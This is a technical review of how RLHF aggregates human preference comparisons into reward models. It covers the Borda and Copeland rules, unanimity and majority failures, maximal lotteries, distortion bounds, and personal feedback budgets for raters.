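# Human feedback on a budget: preference strength, strategic rating and minority protection in reward aggregation

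## How ratings become a reward, and what a feedback budget is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. A rater is a person whose judgments of model outputs, or of rules for model behaviour, shape a model. In the usual form of RLHF, each rater repeatedly picks one response over another, and every pick counts the same. A personal feedback budget would instead give each rater a fixed number of credits to spend across many questions, so they could put more on the questions that matter more to them.

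A language model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. A model with further training, including RLHF, answered in two sentences and stopped.

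RLHF made the success of ChatGPT possible, and it is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to that kind of training, reports that developers often skip preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work, and describes it as good at shaping taste and poor at shaping correctness. Raters therefore still influence mostly tone, length, caution and the handling of contested subjects, where two people can differ without either being wrong. AI judges now supply some of the preference data, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

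### From comparisons to a score

The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. To build the reward model, OpenAI took a language model, removed the part that predicts the next word, and had the rest output the score as a single number.

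The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the exponent is −1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gaps matter, adding ten points to every score wouldn't change any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

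Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If A won 73 comparisons out of 100, the total penalty is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. The fitted gap is the same whether those results came from 73 people who would always pick A and 27 who never would, or from one undecided person who answered 100 times.

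Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked their reward model against this curve in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The match was very good on data about helpfulness, and the predictions became slightly under-confident when they mixed in data about harm. So the scores carry information about how often raters of this sort pick one response over another, which is separate from how much any of them cares.

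In the last step, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward responses with higher scores. The developer subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. This drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Without the penalty, training could push the language model toward odd responses that the reward model overrates.

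In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the ideal solution to this trade-off, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If the starting model would give two responses equally often and one scores 1 point higher, the trained model gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. A response that over a quarter of raters voted against can therefore become almost the only one users see.

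Some developers skip the separate reward model and use the same formula to train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method is called direct preference optimization.

### When raters want different things

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Haste and error explain some of the disagreement, but surely not all of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose.

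Halpern and colleagues explain that standard practice treats all disagreement between raters as noise around a shared judgment. If raters really do want different things, there is no shared judgment to recover, and any single score for a response favours some raters over others. Fitting the reward model is then a way of combining votes, which makes it a problem of social choice, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to combine preferences. RLHF still combines them by a particular rule by default. Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses exactly as the Borda rule would, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it is preferred to the other options.

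*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. In principle, a split among raters should at least show up as a small gap in scores.

Even a perfectly fitted gap would leave out some information. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the safe dose of a common painkiller. Response A gives the figure with a short warning, and response B refers the person to a pharmacist. Ana, who lives far from any pharmacy, values A at 9 and B at 1. Ben, who slightly prefers the cautious answer, values A at 5 and B at 6.

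| | Response A | Response B | Prefers | By how much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 1 | A | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | B | 1 |
| Average | 7 | 3.5 | | |

When these preferences are recorded as comparisons, each outcome gets one vote, so the fitted gap is zero. The last column shows preference intensity, which the comparisons omit. It is how much a person cares about getting one outcome rather than the other. The bottom row shows utilitarian welfare, the average value people get from an outcome, and by that measure A is clearly better. If we add a second person with Ben's views, B wins the comparisons two to one, but the average still favours A, by 6.3 to 4.3.

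The arithmetic depends on Ana's 8 and Ben's 1 being on the same scale, a large assumption that nothing in their choices could confirm. One convention for getting around the problem is to give everyone the same number of credits, which treats each person's total concern as equal. Someone who cares intensely about everything gains nothing from this.

The same gap in the data can appear with a single rater. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the two improvements come out equally large under Bradley–Terry.

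### Two things that go by the name of budget

In most RLHF research, "budget" means the developer's total money or time for collecting labels, which this report calls the annotation budget. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. Much research tries to get more out of this budget by choosing which pairs of responses to show raters.

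Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the problem with 100 items of known value. Their best method repeatedly paired the items whose outcome was hardest to predict, and used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also prioritises near-ties. By contrast, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, introduced two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and their system matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Which pairs are most informative evidently depends on what the developer wants to use them for.

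In the simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, every item has one true value, and the only difficulty is finding it with little feedback. The simulation therefore doesn't address whose preferences count, which matters in the case of Ana and Ben because there is no such value to find.

A personal feedback budget is a fixed number of credits that one rater may spend across many questions. It limits any one person's influence on the result. It also makes raters set priorities, because credits that Ana spends on medical questions can't be spent on questions about tone. Credits buy votes, which are the units of influence. In quadratic voting, the starting point for most of this literature, v votes on one question cost v squared credits, so *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) computes a person's votes as the square root of the credits spent.

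A developer can choose whether to give raters personal budgets, however much money it has. The two kinds of budget interact in one case, when an algorithm picks the questions each rater sees, because that choice also determines what the rater can spend credits on.

### Who has influence when there is no budget

Without personal budgets, a rater's influence depends first on getting hired. OpenAI recruited its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose among them with a screening test. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the group was "clearly not representative" of everyone the models would affect.

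After hiring, the amount of data each worker produces also matters. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. Anthropic judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones it liked. The one per-person limit in InstructGPT applied to customers, with OpenAI keeping at most 200 prompts from any user ID.

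To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, whose preference decided the result. When several people label the same pair, developers commonly take a majority vote, according to *Diverging Preferences*, and discard the minority's labels before training. They usually discard the strength of preferences too. Anthropic's interface let raters say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. Lambert describes the same reduction in other projects.

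These details date from 2022, and more recent ones are scarce. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that preference datasets typically don't record which rater gave which label. This is a practical obstacle to personal budgets, because without that record nobody can limit a rater's total influence after the labels have been collected.

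Unequal influence is not wrong in itself. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, allow that a developer might have reason to give experienced raters more weight, or to discount raters who just follow others. Weights that result from hours worked have no such justification, at least when the raters are expressing values.

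### Whose judgment a rating stands for

Whether raters are expressing values at all depends on their job. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to look at. Under "evidence", they supply independent information about a fact or about what a community believes and wants. Under "authority", they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

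Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and counted it against applicants if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project comes closer to evidence, since it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Jury learning is an example of authority. It models each rater separately and has the developer state openly which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

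A personal budget is of little use when raters stand in for the developer, because the developer can set the weights itself if some questions matter more than others. Whitfill and Slocum do ask raters how much of a fixed total they would pay for an improvement, but they treat the answers as a measure of what the developer wants and say that they face no social choice problem. A budget makes even less sense for factual checks. A pharmacist who can spot wrong doses should flag every one, and a cap on her labels would only discard information.

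The case is different when raters speak for themselves. If the aim is to learn what a community wants, credits can show which questions people care about and which they would happily concede. If raters have a right to a say, an equal allowance gives each the same total say, however many hours they work. Many real tasks mix the roles. For example, "is this answer harmful?" can be a question about both pharmacology and values. Coyne recommends splitting such tasks into separate dimensions and treating each differently, which would allow a budget for the value questions and ordinary unlimited labels for the factual ones.

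On Coyne's account, however, the authority comes from selecting raters randomly or representatively and from the developer agreeing to be bound by what they decide. Credits cannot supply it. Giving forty contractors a hundred credits each would give them equal influence over the decision, but it would still be a decision made by forty contractors.

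## The voting rule inside standard reward training

Standard reward training follows the Borda rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. The exact result holds only under idealised conditions and has a short proof.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Fix one prompt and a pool of possible responses. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The Borda score of y is its average win rate, meaning the chance that a random person prefers y to a random response from the pool:

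Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

Training looks for the scores with the lowest average penalty. At that minimum, a small change to any one score can't reduce the penalty, so the slope with respect to each score must be zero. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the predicted win rate of y against z. Setting the slope for r(y) to zero gives

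average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score. So each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, although predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

Let f(t) be the average win rate the fitted model predicts for a response with score t. A higher score improves the predicted result against every opponent, so f increases with t. The equation above can be written as Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

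The argument assumes that the developer knows the true population shares, that each response's score can vary independently of the others, and that a finite best fit exists. It also assumes that both responses in each pair are drawn from the same distribution. Real datasets cover the possible pairs less evenly, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the dataset contains.

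### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 2 comparisons against blue and 5 against green, a total of 7. Blue wins 3 against each of the others, a total of 6. Green wins only 2, both against blue. The rule therefore ranks red highest, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

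Solving the equations for this example gives green a score of 0, blue 1.24 and red 1.55.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's average is 70% in both columns, as the proof requires, but the fitted scores rank red above blue even though blue wins their direct comparison. Later training magnifies the error. If the starting model gave all three colours equally often, the formula from the previous section with β at 5 would produce a model that answers "red" 82% of the time.

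Green causes the reversal. With only red and blue on the list, blue wins three to two and gets the higher score. Adding green doesn't change how anyone ranks those two. Social choice theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. All five people place green directly below red, so green could be a slightly worse paraphrase of the red answer. A developer who added that paraphrase to the comparisons would make red win.

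The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If raters compared red with blue far more often than they compared either with green, blue would come out ahead again.

### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair in the colour example, blue wins both of its contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. The same proof covers it, because once every P(y ≻ z) is 1 or 0, the average win rate is just the share of contests won. (Labels this clean would push the scores toward infinity, so the fit needs a small penalty on large scores.)

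A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore change which response wins. It also makes a three-to-two split count the same as a five-to-zero vote.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that reward training does agree with the majority for pairs with only one label, like most of those in InstructGPT. But the recorded majority for such a pair is a single person, so this is weak reassurance that reward training agrees with the majority of the wider population.

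### Unanimity, majorities and near-duplicates

Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers response A to response B, A gets the higher score. Borda satisfies this when each response has its own score. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A does at least as well as B against every other response and wins every comparison with B. Copeland also satisfies unanimity.

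Majority consistency requires that a response comes first if more than half of the people rank it first. Borda fails this requirement, as in the colour example, but Copeland meets it. Copeland also meets a stronger condition called pairwise majority consistency, which says that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return that ranking. In the colour example, that ranking is blue, red, green.

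Robustness to near-duplicates matters more for language models than for elections, because a sample of responses often contains the same answer in several wordings. When a near-duplicate is added, it and the original should get nearly equal scores, and all other scores should barely change. Borda also fails this requirement. Suppose the pool contains four wordings of the blue answer, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each wording wins 3 comparisons against red, 3 against green and an average of 2.5 against each of the other three wordings, for a total of 13.5. Red wins 5 against green and 2 against each wording, for a total of 13, so blue now leads even though no rater's opinion of the colours has changed.

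Copeland has a related weakness, since adding another wording of the same response gives an extra win to every response that beats it. This can change the ranking when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, fix the Borda case by reweighting the loss. They give each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, and multiply the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. The four wordings of blue would then share the weight that one had before, and the fitted scores would return to their old values. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted method.

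Their guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly, so that people feel much the same about responses that are close together. It also depends on how someone chooses to measure closeness. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in the dose could be very close under a measure based on wording.

### When responses share parameters

So far each response has had its own score. A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it computes every score from the same parameters. In the simplest version, a language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts only the weights.

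This rules out many rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose only feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight reverses it, so no weight can produce the other four of the six possible rankings.

Such a reward can also reverse a preference that everyone shares, even when some choice of weights would have respected it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other convex losses. Their proof assumes that everyone has ranked every response, so the failure does not come from missing data.

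Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the mechanism with a one-rater example, shown here with numbers filled in. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01). The rater values a response at half its first feature plus its second, so A is worth 0.5 to her, C is worth 0.005 and B is worth 0. She ranks them A, C, B. Training must choose two weights whose squares add up to one. The loss is lowest when almost all the weight is on the first feature, because that puts the widest gap between A and the other two. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, so the reward reverses her preference between them. This mistake adds almost nothing to the loss, because C and B are so close together that no permitted weights could separate them by much.

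With several raters, disagreement has the same effect as the explicit limit on the weights. If two people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction incurs a heavy penalty on one person's comparison, so the weights stay moderate and the comparisons that affect the loss most determine their direction. Ge and colleagues use three responses on which two blocs of voters disagree completely, and add a close copy of each. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the disputed comparisons determine the weights, and these give the original a higher score.

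Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with a richer reward model, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the architecture behind language models. These failures are worst cases that depend on carefully placed responses, and large groups of raters seldom agree perfectly anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, act as the voters, because a response could then do worse on every principle and still get a higher reward.

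Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. The members of each five-person group had ranked four statements. On samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Some of the majority reversals would probably occur even with free scores, because Borda can overrule majorities, but the unanimous reversals would not.

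### Repairs to the loss

An obvious first repair is to penalise the reward only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. Ge and colleagues showed that this achieves pairwise majority consistency whenever the weights can produce the required ranking. It doesn't guarantee unanimity, and they proved that no linear rule based only on majorities can. Xiao and colleagues also weight the loss by majorities, and their method has both properties according to Nasipuri and colleagues, but it allows each response's score to be set freely.

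Ge and colleagues' solution does not minimize a loss. It fills the ranking from the top, one place at a time. At each place, it puts the remaining response with the highest Copeland score, provided that the ranking can still agree with every unanimous preference and be produced by some set of weights. To ensure that such a ranking exists, they assume that some set of weights could produce each person's own ranking.

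Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. The difference between the features of the two responses gives each comparison a direction and a length. If comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two voters want different things. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Pairwise majority consistency fails even when the comparisons meet both conditions.

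Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumptions about the voters. They allow a small correction to each response's linear score, and use linear programming to find the smallest corrections that make the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and with as many majority preferences as their method can keep after breaking any cycles. New responses have no correction, so the developer can deploy only the linear part. The method therefore also penalizes that part for the comparisons it gets wrong. On the Habermas Machine data, the method reversed 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the majority ones. These rates are much lower than Bradley–Terry's, but Nasipuri and colleagues computed them on the same rankings they used to fit the rewards, and predicting preferences about new statements is harder.

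### Lotteries in place of scores

When majority preferences form a circle, no set of scores can match them. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Matching each result requires a score gap of 0.69, or 2.08 in total, but gaps around a circle always add up to zero. The circle can appear even when every individual's ranking is consistent. Dong and colleagues found that better features make this worse in one respect, because there are more circles among the responses when a reward model can tell more of them apart. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

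The main alternative is to choose a lottery, which gives each response a probability, instead of a single winner. Two lotteries are compared by drawing one response from each and seeing which response more people prefer. A maximal lottery does at least as well, on average, as any lottery it is compared with. If one response, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%, so the colour example yields blue. A Condorcet winner exists whenever majority preferences form no circles, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), and it can also exist when they do.

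When three responses beat each other in a circle by equal margins, the maximal lottery picks each with probability one third. If instead A beats B by 60 percentage points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 20, the lottery picks C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. Against A, for instance, C is picked 60% of the time and wins by 20 points, while B is picked 20% of the time and loses by 60, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

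Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. The language model then learns to maximise its win rate against the opponent that does best against it. In practice, the opponents come from its own earlier versions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. In their controlled experiments, this approach followed majorities and handled circular preferences and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF.

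Halpern and colleagues add that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case welfare guarantee, up to small terms, among rules that use only anonymous comparisons of this kind. Exact copies don't affect the maximal lottery that Nash learning produces, but near-copies can change it, however close they are. A user may also object to the lottery itself, since two people who ask the same contested question can get different answers by chance.

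### The case for compromise

Whether Borda's failure to follow the majority is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Everyone in the colour example ranks red first or second, while two people out of five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broad acceptability over narrower but stronger support, which a company with one model for millions of users might want. They also report the classic criticism that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

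Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, doubt that majority consistency has a clear meaning for a preference model, which doesn't have to pick a single winner. Hollender and Kraiczy object that pairwise majority consistency makes the result change too abruptly. If 51% of voters want one thing and 49% another, their version of the condition gives the 51% everything, and a shift of two points would reverse the outcome. A developer may prefer an outcome in between. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that aims for proportional influence but violates pairwise majority consistency at every finite setting of its main parameter.

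Borda also takes crude account of preference intensity, because it in effect treats distance in a ranking as a measure of how much someone cares. The two people who prefer red each rank blue two steps below it, for a total of four steps. The three who prefer blue each rank red one step below it, for a total of three. The difference is red's lead of one win.

But the second step exists only because green is on the list. If the developer sampled five shades of green instead of one, the people who prefer red would seem to care three times as much as before, with twelve steps in total to the other side's three, though their feelings hadn't changed. A rater who understood the rule could deliberately exaggerate her preference by ranking her favorite's rival below options she likes less.

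## What is lost when preference strength is not recorded

Comparisons carry some information about how much people care, because a person who barely prefers one response will sometimes pick the other. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with values of their own. Someone who values response A at u(A) and response B at u(B) then picks A with probability

σ(η(u(A) − u(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, values run from 0 to 1, and η measures how sharply choices follow values. With η at 5, a person whose values for two options differ by 0.8 picks their favourite 98% of the time, compared with 62% for a person whose values differ by 0.1. A developer who could ask one person the same question hundreds of times, and get a fresh answer each time, could work out the gap from the win rate. This inference becomes unreliable when the developer pools single answers from many people.

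### Two towns with the same win rate

In two hypothetical large towns, Aston and Barton, η is 5 and everyone compares A with B. In Aston, one person in five is much like Ana from the painkiller example and the rest are much like Ben. In Barton, everyone's preferences are reversed.

| | One person in five | The other four in five | A's win rate | A's average lead in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
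| Aston | Prefers A by 0.78, picks A 98% of the time | Prefer B by 0.10, pick A 38% of the time | 50% | +0.08 |
| Barton | Prefers B by 0.78, picks A 2% of the time | Prefer A by 0.10, pick A 62% of the time | 50% | −0.08 |

If each person answers once, the data from Aston, from Barton, and from a town where nobody cared would all look like tosses of a fair coin. A is better in Aston and B is better in Barton, so no rule that uses only these answers can pick the better response in both.

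The logistic curve causes this by flattening as the gap in value grows, because nobody can pick a response more than 100% of the time. Ana's gap is about eight times Ben's, but her chance of picking her preferred response is only four times as far from 50% (48 points against 12). Four people like Ben therefore cancel out one like Ana. If the chance of picking A rose linearly with the gap, the average win rate would depend only on the average gap, and comparisons would identify the better response.

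Halpern and colleagues state that whenever the link between value and choice is nonlinear, two populations can have the same win rates but different welfare, even with only two responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a family of such populations, each with two equally common types of user.

The problem can arise even without disagreement between people. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that can't tell certain queries apart and so has to use one strategy for all of them. Each query then acts like a voter. Suppose strategy A is worth 1 on two queries and 0 on a third, strategy B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C is worth 0.9 on all three. C ranks second on every query. The Borda scores are 4 for A, 3 for C and 2 for B, so reward training picks A, even though A's total value is 2 and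 C's is 2.7.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any training algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, the loss factor grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They think this helps explain why preference training has done little for reasoning habits such as backtracking, which can make an answer look messier on easy questions but correct it on hard ones.

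### How large the loss can be

Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a rule delivers from the information it has. Write W(x) for the average value people get from option x, and W(f) for the average value they get when rule f chooses. Then

distortion of f = the largest value, over all populations, of (highest W(x)) / W(f)

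The ratio is taken in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, so it does not reflect a shortage of data. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best option, while a distortion of 3 means that in some population it delivers a third of what was possible.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived bounds for people who follow the Bradley–Terry model individually. (They write β for η.) If each person gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

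(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 once η is above 4 or so. This is the steepness of the logistic curve at an even split divided by its average steepness out to the largest possible gap, so it measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. For reward training without the penalty for drift, the worst case lies between about η, when η is large, and the square of the expression above, which is of order η².

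| η | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for reward training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower limit resembles Aston with many more options. Let η be 5, and suppose 9% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 91% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.04. Comparisons between any two options then split almost exactly 50:50, and slightly adjusting the numbers makes the split exact. The special option is worth about 0.09 on average and the others about 0.04, but no rule can tell from these comparisons which option is special, so with many options it will nearly always pick one of the others.

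Nash learning reaches this lower limit exactly. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population average but does not extend to subgroups.

The loss is worse when people choose more consistently, because their inconsistency carries the information about preference strength. If everyone always picked the option they preferred, comparisons would show only the direction of each preference, and Gölz and colleagues note that Borda's distortion is then infinite.

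The ratios also depend on where zero is set. Adding the same amount to all of a person's values wouldn't change any of their choices, but it would change the distortion. If even the worst response were worth 0.5 to everyone, no rule could have a distortion above 2. The largest ratios come from populations in which most people get almost nothing from any option, which seems a poor description of people choosing between two competent chatbot answers.

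### The penalty for drift, and a reply

Gölz and colleagues found much worse results for reward training with the penalty for drift, where distortion can grow exponentially with η. In their example, η is 10 and two people in 10,000 value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The comparison data contain c about 22,000 times as often as a or b, so nearly every comparison that involves a or b is against c. Both almost always lose, but the minority gives b slightly more wins (about 2.5 per 10,000 comparisons, against 2.2 for a), so b gets a higher score than a.

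The starting model almost never writes c, and the limit on drift stops it from learning to. Training can therefore only shift the model between a and b. The model shifts toward b, which is worth 0.0002 on average, even though a is worth 0.1, 500 times as much.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. (Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) Their analysis differs from the original in two main assumptions. They clip the rewards to limit extreme scores. They also set a limit, B, on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the starting model. In the example with a, b and c, that logarithm is already about 9 for a and b.

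Under these assumptions, and for a representative range of penalty strengths, the worst-case distortion is of order ηB, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses, the distortion is of order η, which no rule can improve on by more than a constant factor. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

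The two papers are consistent, and the reply suggests that the exponential result has more to do with how data is collected than with reward training itself. Developers should be fairly safe from it if raters compare fresh responses from the starting model, but they can be less sure if they reuse an old dataset or let an algorithm pick the most informative pairs. Gölz and colleagues also showed that distortion has no upper limit when the dataset's pairing of responses is skewed enough. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked systems more often.

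Better data collection doesn't remove the lower limit of about η/2, however. Getting below it requires a different kind of question or further assumptions about the people answering.

### Asking each person more than once

The most direct approach is to ask the same person about the same pair several times. Three answers each would separate Aston from Barton, because in Aston 23% of people would pick A all three times and 19% would pick B all three times, and in Barton these figures are swapped. Two answers each would not be enough, since in both towns 31% of people would pick A twice and 31% would pick B twice. People like Ana give the same answer almost every time, so they stand out more as the number of repeats rises.

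Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that if the two closest options differ by Δ in average value, a correct ranking requires a number of repeats per person proportional to log(1/Δ), and that a number of that order is enough. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the repeats needed.

The obvious method does far worse. It estimates each person's gap by the best fit within the permitted range and then averages the estimates. A person with the largest possible gap can come out too low but never too high, and this bias shrinks so slowly that the same change in Δ multiplies the repeats by about 100. One of Aiyer and Shao's corrections gives a person who picks A in W answers out of d the score

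(H(W) − H(d − W)) / η, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

On average, this score equals the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the person's true gap, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

The method needs η to be known and the same for everyone. It also needs each answer to be independent of the ones before, which is harder to arrange because people remember their earlier answers. If a rater simply repeats her first answer, the extra questions add nothing. Many raters also answer too few questions. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

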